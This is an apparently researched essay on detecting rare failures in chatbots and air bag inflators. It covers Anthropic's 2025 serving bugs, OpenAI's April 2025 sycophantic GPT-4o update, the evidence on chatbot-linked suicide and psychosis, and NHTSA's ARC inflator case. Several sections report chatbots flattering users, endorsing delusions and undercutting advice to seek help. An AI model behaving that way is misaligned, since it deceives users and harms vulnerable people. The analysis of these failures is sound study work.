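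Reichherzer and colleagues built the altered model by measuring how safety training had changed each token's probability, then reversing that change and continuing past the original model until the failure became common. They then extrapolated back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. In one test, the model had to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand runs of each version usually showed no failure, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training had helped. The new method needed about 1,000 labelled runs, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It requires the full token probabilities from both versions, which outsiders can get only for models with published weights.

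*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. The method repeatedly shifts computation to the partly written answers that look most likely to end in failure. All of these methods need someone to specify the failure first, which Anthropic could not do in August 2025.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

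When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that arose in 2025 in the systems around the model. The service ran on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs affected how it routed requests and generated tokens.

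| Fault | Began | Models affected | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | August 25 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 |

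The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

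After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later messages tended to go there too, so some users probably had one bad answer after another while others had none. If each message had been misrouted independently, even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted. A Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Google's service never noticed any decline, which fits the tiny share of requests affected there.

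The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for an occasional missing token. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search gave completely wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which calculations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

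Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect it. The evaluations also didn't run continuously on the live service. Even if they had, the decline would have been hard to detect in an overall average. Suppose being sent to the wrong server doubled a task's failure rate from 5% to 10%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 5.04%, and detecting that would take more than four million runs before the change and the same number after. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 430 runs on each.

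Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations where something had gone wrong, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to recent changes in its systems, so nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

Detailed user reports helped Anthropic isolate the first bugs, according to its status log *Model output quality* (2025). On September 9 the company listed two bugs as resolved but kept investigating because users were still complaining about Opus 4.1. Three days later it found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. It might have missed this if it had stopped investigating after the first plausible explanation.

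For Sonnet 4, Anthropic reversed the change behind the compiler bug without reproducing the bug in that model. This was sensible, since it had confirmed the bug in another model and reversing the change had little downside. The company also switched to an exact search for the most probable tokens, added a check for unexpected characters and began running quality tests on the live service.

### The Claude Code failures of 2026

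Those measures did not prevent the three Claude Code problems the following spring, which arose in the product built around the model. The bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning was hard to reproduce partly because of two unrelated experiments. One changed how the company's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

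The bug also led to a complaint that seemed unrelated to forgetfulness. Because it discarded the reasoning, the service couldn't reuse stored work from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An investigator who sorted complaints into answer quality and billing would have separated two effects of one fault, as the codes did for GM's ignition switch.

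Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that before then, many users had assumed they were causing the problem. Users who blame themselves are less likely to report a failure, so the complaints may have understated the problem. Others were angry, and Fortune (2026) quotes some who felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. It now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, and to release risky changes gradually.

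### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fault came from training, so every copy of the model had it, and reproducing it didn't depend on using a particular server or leaving a session idle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update still passed its tests.

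OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI discounted their warning because the test users had responded positively.

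More test users would not have helped. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so OpenAI's A/B test could have registered the fault as an improvement. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the training. Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 failed for a different reason, as they were too insensitive to detect a decline.

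OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns like those of the expert testers, even when the A/B results look good.

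## Telling harm caused by a chatbot from coincidence

Engineers can rerun a prompt to measure how often a model flatters its users, but they can't rerun the weeks before a suicide or a psychotic episode to test whether a chatbot caused it. Both also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. That count doesn't measure how many of the people in those cases would have come to harm anyway. A better starting point is an estimate of how much harm would occur among users if chatbots had no effect.

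### Deaths and illness to expect anyway

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to an OpenAI product manager cited by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine per 100,000. Published estimates of new psychosis cases vary more, but 25 to 50 per 100,000 people a year is a reasonable range.

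| Event | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected yearly among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 9 | 108,000 |
| First episode of psychosis | 25 to 50 | 300,000 to 600,000 |

The first row comes to about 300 deaths a day. The suicide rate is from the year before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT could not have affected it. Counting mania without psychosis would raise the figure in the second row.

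The calculation treats every weekly user as a separate person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI may count people with several accounts or devices more than once. If the 1.2 billion users were really 900 million people, the expected number of suicides would be 81,000.

This estimate also assumes that users have the same suicide risk as everyone else, which is unlikely. Young children seldom use ChatGPT and almost never die by suicide, so the rate among users could be higher than the rate for all ages. Rates also differ a lot between countries. If users' suicide rate were half or twice the world's, the expected number would be 54,000 or 216,000. For psychosis, the age group that uses chatbots most may also be the one at highest risk. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21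 used generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at those ages.

On any of these assumptions, tens of thousands of people a year would die by suicide within days of using ChatGPT even if it had no influence on them. Newspapers could report one of these coincidental cases every day for years. Many of the chat histories would also be disturbing. If one in ten of the people who died had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, there would be about 11,000 such histories a year.

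But the large number of suicides expected among ChatGPT users anyway is no evidence that ChatGPT is safe. If it raised their suicide rate by 1%, that would mean about 1,080 extra deaths a year, more than 30 times the number of coordinated lawsuits. Such an increase would be hard to detect because nobody knows the expected number of suicides to within 1%, or even 20%. Random variation wouldn't hide it, because a Poisson count of 108,000 typically varies by only about 330.

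### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can see how many users write about a crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gives the shares in the table. The last column applies them to the November 2026 user count, assuming the shares haven't changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users at 1.2 billion |
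|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The company wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and then estimated how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

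OpenAI warned that its system has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.068% of users, close to the published 0.07%, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the system's error rates, so the true share could be well below 0.07%, or above it if many people in crisis write nothing that the system recognises.

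None of these figures measures harm caused by ChatGPT. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and someone who has been ill for years counts toward the 0.07% if the illness shows in a conversation. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described parental controls and a planned way for adults to name a trusted contact. Medical researchers were still citing the October 2025 shares a year after their publication.

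### Who reports harm

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. The people affected sent 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others sent 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

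The researchers present this as an early signal and make no claim about prevalence or cause. Everyone in the sample came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so it includes no one who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand accounts but only 9% of the accounts written by other people. Some relatives may not have known about a diagnosis or thought to mention it, so a family's statement that someone had no history of mental illness needs checking against medical records.

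### Timing and transcripts

A cause has to come before its effect, and chat logs record the time of every message. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, so doctors investigated physical illness as well.

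Heavy chatbot use that comes before a psychotic episode may not have caused it, because psychosis often develops gradually. Someone in the early stages who is sleeping badly and withdrawing from friends may turn to a chatbot for company, in which case the illness led to the chatbot use. To rule this out, an investigator needs evidence of how the person was doing before the heavy use began, from messages to friends, school or work records, or earlier conversations with the chatbot.

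*Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that a chatbot and a user's mental illness can reinforce each other. If the chatbot agrees with a suspicion, the user may become more certain, and their more confident messages may lead the chatbot to agree more strongly. A transcript can show whether this happened and who introduced each idea. The evidence of the chatbot's influence is much stronger if the chatbot first suggested that the user had a special mission than if the user had already believed it for years.

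Even when a transcript contains harmful replies, the chatbot may be only part of the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin regard the chatbot as one of several factors and substance use as the main one.

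Researchers can test whether the replies in such transcripts were flukes by replaying the conversations to models. *DelusionEval* (2026) took conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, cut them into 677 test histories and gave these to current models. The models still showed behaviours linked to delusional spirals. The histories came from conversations that had gone badly, so the results don't show how often a typical user gets such replies.

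Another test compared replies to psychotic and control prompts. According to Psychiatric News, with the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic prompts. With a newer paid version, they were nine times higher. Both tests support the claim that the models had a systematic fault, but they can't show how often it made anyone ill.

The studies may also share some cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 users, some of whom came through the Human Line Project, the group that collected the 185 accounts. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate groups of people would be.

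### Dose and response

If chatbots cause harm, people who use them more should usually suffer more harm. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of the others. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms.

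The pattern only loosely fits a dose effect, in which heavier use would cause more harm. On a 27-point scale of depression symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between the two groups of users could easily be chance, but there is no sign of extra harm from heavier use. Perlis and colleagues say they would see the same results if depression led people to use AI more.

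Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall use had no association with depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for programming, and the association with programming was a little stronger. Using AI for programming seems unlikely to worsen someone's mood more than using it for companionship, so differences between the students probably explain at least some of these results.

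Neither survey measured psychosis or suicide, which are too rare to study well in a survey of this size. Even a group of 20,000 people would normally have only about two suicides and five to ten first episodes of psychosis in a year.

### Comparing people with themselves and with others

Investigators can remove differences between people by comparing each person's periods of use and non-use. Suppose they have the chat logs of 300 people who developed psychosis, and they compare the week before each person's first symptoms with a week three months earlier. If 45 people used a chatbot for over three hours a day only in the later week, and 15 did so only in the earlier one, heavy use was three times as common just before the illness among these 60 people. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness can't explain the difference because they are the same for each person in both weeks.

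Something that changes over a few months, such as a bereavement, a new drug or a run of sleepless nights, might still lead to both heavy chatbot use and psychosis. The method also needs an accurate date for the first symptoms, but of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, only 86 gave even the month when the harm began.

Matched controls deal with some of these changes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users before and after they took up AI companions with similar users who didn't, over the same period. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the companion users. If posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose from 2% to 3% among companion users and from 2% to 2.4% among controls, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points.

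The study found that after people started using companions, their posts showed more interest in other people, but also more signs of depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They wrote more about grief too. The companion could have caused that increase, or some people could have started using one after a death or a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully correct for the second possibility.

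### What hospital records show

The largest clinical study to date comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, then read the matching notes of patients with a psychotic disorder.

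| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The high share of first episodes could mean that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. But a doctor treating a first episode is also more likely to look for a trigger, ask about chatbots and write down the answer. The raters put only three of the 28 in the category for new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In 18, they judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms.

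The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total, which Bergson and colleagues say "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity means very little, because 0.013% is the share of mental health patients with a documented case over more than three years, while the closest OpenAI figure is the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Vanderbilt's doctors also didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the real number of cases was probably higher.

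Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar Danish search of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. It found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. It also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, for example to learn about their condition or relieve loneliness. Neither study can show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

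*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks doctors should act before the question is settled. He argues in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These positions are compatible because a doctor needs much less evidence to advise a patient with a history of psychosis against long chatbot sessions than a scientist needs to establish a cause.

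### Changes after a model update

Comparing cases before and after an update avoids the problem of ill people choosing to use chatbots more, because an update changes the model for millions of people at once, whatever their state of mind. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up 57% of the study, so a steady rate would have produced about 16. But the number of ChatGPT users was also growing, and Østergaard believes that part of the rise in the Danish records came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

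Morrin and colleagues found that most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025, and they note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update alone can't easily explain six months of cases. Memory across conversations arrived the same month and stayed, so it could have contributed to the later ones. The survey opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report recent events, which may also explain some of the clustering.

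OpenAI's later updates offer a better test. If the older models' replies were causing crises, people who received a newer model should have had fewer crises than similar people still waiting for it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations than the August version. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though some still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

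OpenAI has enough users for such a comparison. It could release a safer model to randomly chosen users first and compare them with the rest, without giving anyone a worse model than they already had. Detecting a 5% relative change in the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, starting from 0.15%, would take about four million people in each group. Detecting the same relative change in deaths would take about 70 million people in each group, followed for a year with complete death records.

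Counting signs of crisis in conversations can be misleading because the new model may change what people write. A user who gets a helpline number instead of a sympathetic conversation might stop mentioning suicide without feeling any better. Hospital or death records would avoid this problem, but linking them to chat accounts would require strict privacy protection and probably users' consent.

### One person and a population

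As in the dispute over Toyota's electronics, whether a chatbot caused one person's death is a separate question from whether chatbots raise the suicide rate among their users.

If users have $R$ times the risk they would have had without the chatbot, the share of their cases that are extra is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}.$$

If chatbot use increases the risk of a harm by 1%, about one in 100 cases among users is extra. If it tripled the risk among very heavy users, two in three of their cases would be extra. Without other evidence, the share of extra cases is a starting estimate of the chance that the chatbot caused a particular case. A transcript can then raise or lower that estimate substantially.

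A chatbot could also cause individual suicides without raising the population rate. If ChatGPT caused 2,000 suicides a year and prevented 2,000 others by persuading people to seek help, the total would stay at 108,000. A study would correctly find no increase, even though 2,000 families would be right to blame the chatbot.

A chatbot may contribute to harm when a user confides in it instead of in a person who could help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 when she confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Even if every reply had been kind and sensible, the chatbot could have contributed to her death if she would otherwise have told someone who could have stepped in. Investigators can't tell from the transcript alone whether she would have.

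### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that Raine had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use.

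The first of these points is evidence that ChatGPT was not the original cause of his suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT could still have contributed to the harm, and California's courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, which need not be the only cause. Besides the 100 appeals to seek help, the jury would need to see the replies in between, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and undermine that advice a few messages later.

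Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. If the internal warnings existed, they would bear on whether OpenAI was negligent, but they couldn't show that the model caused a particular death.

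Other plaintiffs were already ill. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. The central question is whether the episode would have been as severe, or ended the same way, without the chatbot's replies. His earlier episodes could help answer it, especially any from before he used ChatGPT.

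In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared the same lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages, so the eight suits are closer to one account of the evidence than to eight. News coverage can also make one case look like two. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit that October over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's December article about a 15-year-old from Lebanon seems to describe the same boy.

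## Deciding on very few failures: the air bag inflator cases

Tens of thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence on them, so we can learn little about its effect from a list of such deaths. By contrast, an air bag inflator, the metal canister that fills the bag with gas in a crash, almost never bursts unless it is defective, so even one rupture is suspicious. It is harder to decide how many other inflators to treat as defective because of that rupture.

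NHTSA has twice in recent years had to decide whether a small number of ruptured air bag inflators showed a defect. One case involved seven ruptures among about 51 million inflators designed by the Tennessee company ARC Automotive, and the dispute lasted most of a decade. In the other, the agency made an initial finding of a defect less than six months after opening its investigation into a Chinese replacement inflator, which had ruptured twelve times and was installed in an unknown number of cars.

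### What US law counts as a defect

The Safety Act, the law that governs car recalls, defines a defect as "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", which is nearly circular. A recall also requires the defect to create an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one. Courts interpreted these requirements in a series of cases against General Motors, which lawyers name after the part or car involved.

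NHTSA reviewed most of these cases in its August 2024 decision on ARC's inflators (Federal Register, 2024). In Wheels (1975), the appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a "significant" number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a trivial ("de minimis") number. The court didn't set a figure. The number needed depends on what the part does, how it failed and how many others failed, and the government doesn't have to find the engineering cause. A phrase from Pitman Arms (1977), a case about a steering part, contrasts such failures with "occasional or isolated" ones, though GM says the phrase comes from the dissent.

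Severity matters most for the second requirement. In Carburetors (1977), which concerned engine fires, the court held that even a "negligible" number of expected incidents can be too many if the danger is great enough. But the defect in that case was already established. NHTSA can therefore use Carburetors to argue that a rare rupture is an unreasonable risk, but it still has to show that the inflators are defective.

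The court in Wheels also described a "commonsense" balancing of safety against cost, since nobody can build tires that never wear out. In X-Cars (1987), a case about brakes that allegedly locked the rear wheels too early, a court weighed severity, frequency and cost, and GM won. A list of exploding inflators is much more informative than a list of skids, which can't reveal a defect without a comparison because every make of car skids sometimes.

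### NHTSA's risk matrix

The matrix from the first section rates failures by severity, frequency and whether the driver gets any warning. ARC's inflators are at the extreme on severity and warning. A rupture can throw metal into the driver's neck, and ARC's own engineers scored its severity ten out of ten. Neither the owner nor a mechanic can tell beforehand which inflator will burst. The inflators' place in the matrix therefore depends on frequency, which depends on whether one counts ruptures per inflator made or per air bag deployed.

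Some manufacturers complained that NHTSA had not followed its own matrix. The agency replied that the matrix only helps staff decide what to investigate and doesn't determine recalls. But elsewhere in the decision it cites the same three factors as considerations in a recall. Manufacturers therefore know what NHTSA will consider, but not how rare a potentially fatal failure has to be for the agency to decide against a recall.

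### Seven ruptures

ARC's inflators store gas under pressure. In a crash, burning propellant heats the gas, which escapes through a single hole at the top of a central tube. Workers join the parts by friction welding, which spins one piece against another until the metal melts. The process leaves excess metal, called weld flash, along the seam. If a loose piece blocks the hole when the air bag deploys, pressure can build until the tube stretches, splits and flies out.

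| Crash | Vehicle | Factory | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009, Ohio | 2002 Chrysler Town & Country | Knoxville | Hole visibly blocked; ARC suspected a broken piece of a welding tool |
| April 2014, New Mexico | 2004 Kia Optima | Knoxville | Too much pressure; no blockage left in the hole |
| September 2017, Pennsylvania | 2011 Chevrolet Malibu | Reynosa | Weld failed; tube did not stretch |
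| August 2021, Michigan | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa | Too much pressure; X-rays showed no blockage |
| October 2021, Kentucky | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa | Material in the hole; GM suggested headrest fabric |
| December 2021, California | 2016 Audi A3 e-tron | Reynosa | Too much pressure; the key piece was never found |
| March 2023, Michigan | 2017 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa | Hole completely blocked |

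The fourth rupture killed a driver, and the others injured at least seven people. Four more inflators burst abroad, and one of them killed a driver in Canada.

NHTSA began investigating ARC Automotive's inflators in July 2015 and asked the company for a recall in April 2023. ARC refused, calling the ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies". It also objected that the agency had no objective engineering conclusion, only a hypothesis about weld slag (another name for weld flash). NHTSA issued an initial decision against the inflators that September and a longer version, with more evidence, in August 2024.

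ARC's description doesn't settle whether the failures were isolated. A piece of weld flash may well end up in a random place. But if the welding process keeps producing loose pieces and nobody checks for them, the ruptures share a cause that makes further ruptures more likely, so they are systematic in the sense used here.

### One count, three rates

The number of ruptures was never in dispute, but the rate was.

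| Exposure | Number | Ruptures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Inflators made | About 51 million | 0.14 |
| Deployments, first estimate | 2.6 million | 2.7 |
| Deployments, revised estimate | 1,349,802 | 5.2 |

ARC and several carmakers preferred the first row. ARC argued that the total number of inflators is known, while deployments have to be estimated, and that totals are easier to compare with those of other companies. GM pointed out that NHTSA had used the total population in an earlier investigation of exhaust pipe tips on the Mini Cooper S. NHTSA replied that an exhaust tip can cause harm without first being triggered, whereas an inflator can rupture only when the air bag deploys.

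NHTSA is right about the risk to someone whose air bag is about to deploy. But changing the denominator doesn't change how many people get hurt. The rate in the last row is about 38 times the rate in the first only because very few inflators ever deploy.

The revised estimate comes from a model in which NHTSA changed its assumptions about how often driver and passenger air bags deploy, how quickly cars leave the road and how much driving declines as cars age. Even if the model's figure of 1.35 million deployments is correct, the rupture rate is uncertain because there were only seven ruptures. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of seven is 2.8 to 14.4, or 2.1 to 10.7 ruptures per million deployments (one in 480,000 to one in 94,000). The first estimate of 2.7 per million is inside this range, so the uncertainty from having so few ruptures is larger than the gap between the agency's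 two estimates.

### The forecast of future ruptures

According to WardsAuto, ARC calculated that NHTSA's original failure rate implied three more ruptures over the next 33 years. The company said this "cannot possibly be deemed non-de minimis".

NHTSA's revision nearly doubled the rupture rate, but this would raise the forecast from three future ruptures to about six only if the forecast of future deployments stayed the same. Three ruptures at the original rate correspond to about 1.1 million future deployments, or 43% of the 2.6 million the agency then thought had already happened. If the old method overestimated past and future deployments by the same factor, the forecast is still 43% of the seven past ruptures, or three. The revised forecast also depends on how quickly older cars leave the road.

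Statistical uncertainty in the past rate alone puts the forecast between about 1.2 and 6.2 ruptures, and chance would add further variation. NHTSA argued that it didn't need a forecast, because an inflator that can throw shrapnel at a driver is an unreasonable risk even if ruptures are very rare. This argument addresses severity but doesn't show that 51 million inflators share a defect.

### Why 918 test deployments settled so little

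Early in the investigation, manufacturers collected 918 ARC inflators from salvage yards and set them off. None ruptured, and some companies took this as evidence that there was no defect. NHTSA objected that most of the inflators dated from 2001 to 2004 and all came from Chrysler, Kia and GM vehicles, so they represented only part of the total.

A perfectly representative sample would hardly have been more useful. At 5.2 ruptures per million, the expected number in 918 deployments is

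$$918 \times \frac{7}{1{,}349{,}802} \approx 0.005.$$

The chance of seeing no rupture was therefore about 99.5% even if NHTSA's estimate was right. By the formula from the section on reproducing failures, 918 tests without a rupture are compatible with a rupture rate of up to one in 306, which is 630 times NHTSA's estimate. At the rate NHTSA estimated, a test would need about 578,000 inflators to have a 95% chance of producing at least one rupture.

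The test did provide some evidence against a much worse defect, such as the one in Takata's inflators, which caused the largest air bag recalls in US history. By May 2016 Takata had tested 245,000 of its inflators, and 660 (0.27%) had ruptured. At that rate, 918 tests would have had a 92% chance of producing at least one rupture. Blomquist, an expert who reported on petitions about Takata's inflators, explains that even a rate near 1% is hard to detect with small samples. NHTSA's revised estimate for ARC's inflators is nearly 2,000 times lower than that.

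X-rays of the salvaged inflators were more informative than the deployments. They showed debris intruding on the exit hole in seven of the 918, and all seven deployed normally. If the sample was typical, about 10,300 of the 1.35 million inflators that deployed in crashes had similar debris, and at most seven of those ruptured. Debris may be necessary for most ruptures, but something else must usually go wrong too.

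In 2016, ARC produced ruptures in four of 50 deployments in its own laboratory and identified five manufacturing variables that seemed to contribute when they were outside their limits. Further attempts in 2017 to reproduce the failure more precisely did not succeed. These experiments help explain how an inflator can burst, but the 8% failure rate doesn't apply to the inflators in people's cars.

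### Did the welding link the ruptures?

All five ARC factories used the same friction welding process, as did Delphi, which made about 11 million of the inflators under licence. The inflators that ruptured in the field or in factory tests came from different years, factories and production lines. NHTSA concluded that the welding process was the common factor and that every inflator was therefore at risk.

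GM objected that the ruptures had different causes. It wrote that the evidence ruled out weld slag in at least four of the seven and that NHTSA was alleging "a defect that the agency cannot conclusively identify". The table above partly supports GM. Investigators saw material in the hole in only three cases, and in two of those the manufacturers suggested another source for it. In the Malibu, a weld failed instead. NHTSA answered that the force of a rupture can knock a blockage loose and that weak welds and excess flash both come from friction welding.

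The factory tests are the best evidence for NHTSA's explanation. ARC regularly sets off a few inflators from each production run, and at least 23 ruptures in these tests resembled the field failures. A group of manufacturers studied 14 test ruptures involving passenger air bags. All 14 inflators had burst from too much pressure and showed signs of an obstructed hole. Engineers could examine every piece of these inflators, which they often couldn't do after a crash.

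In August 2017 ARC began inspecting the inside of each new inflator with an automated camera, and by March 2023 ARC had rejected 195,166. The rejection rate can't be calculated without the number inspected. NHTSA knew of no rupture in an inflator that had passed this inspection, but these newer inflators had had less time in which to deploy. If 100,000 of them had deployed, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no rupture even at the old rate, so the absence of ruptures wouldn't show that the inspection worked.

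NHTSA also cited ARC's 2020 patent application for a new inflator, in which ARC called an existing two-weld design "problematic" and said it increased the potential for loose particles. Inventors usually emphasise the faults of older designs, so the application is weaker evidence than the factory tests. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ruptures were unconnected accidents.

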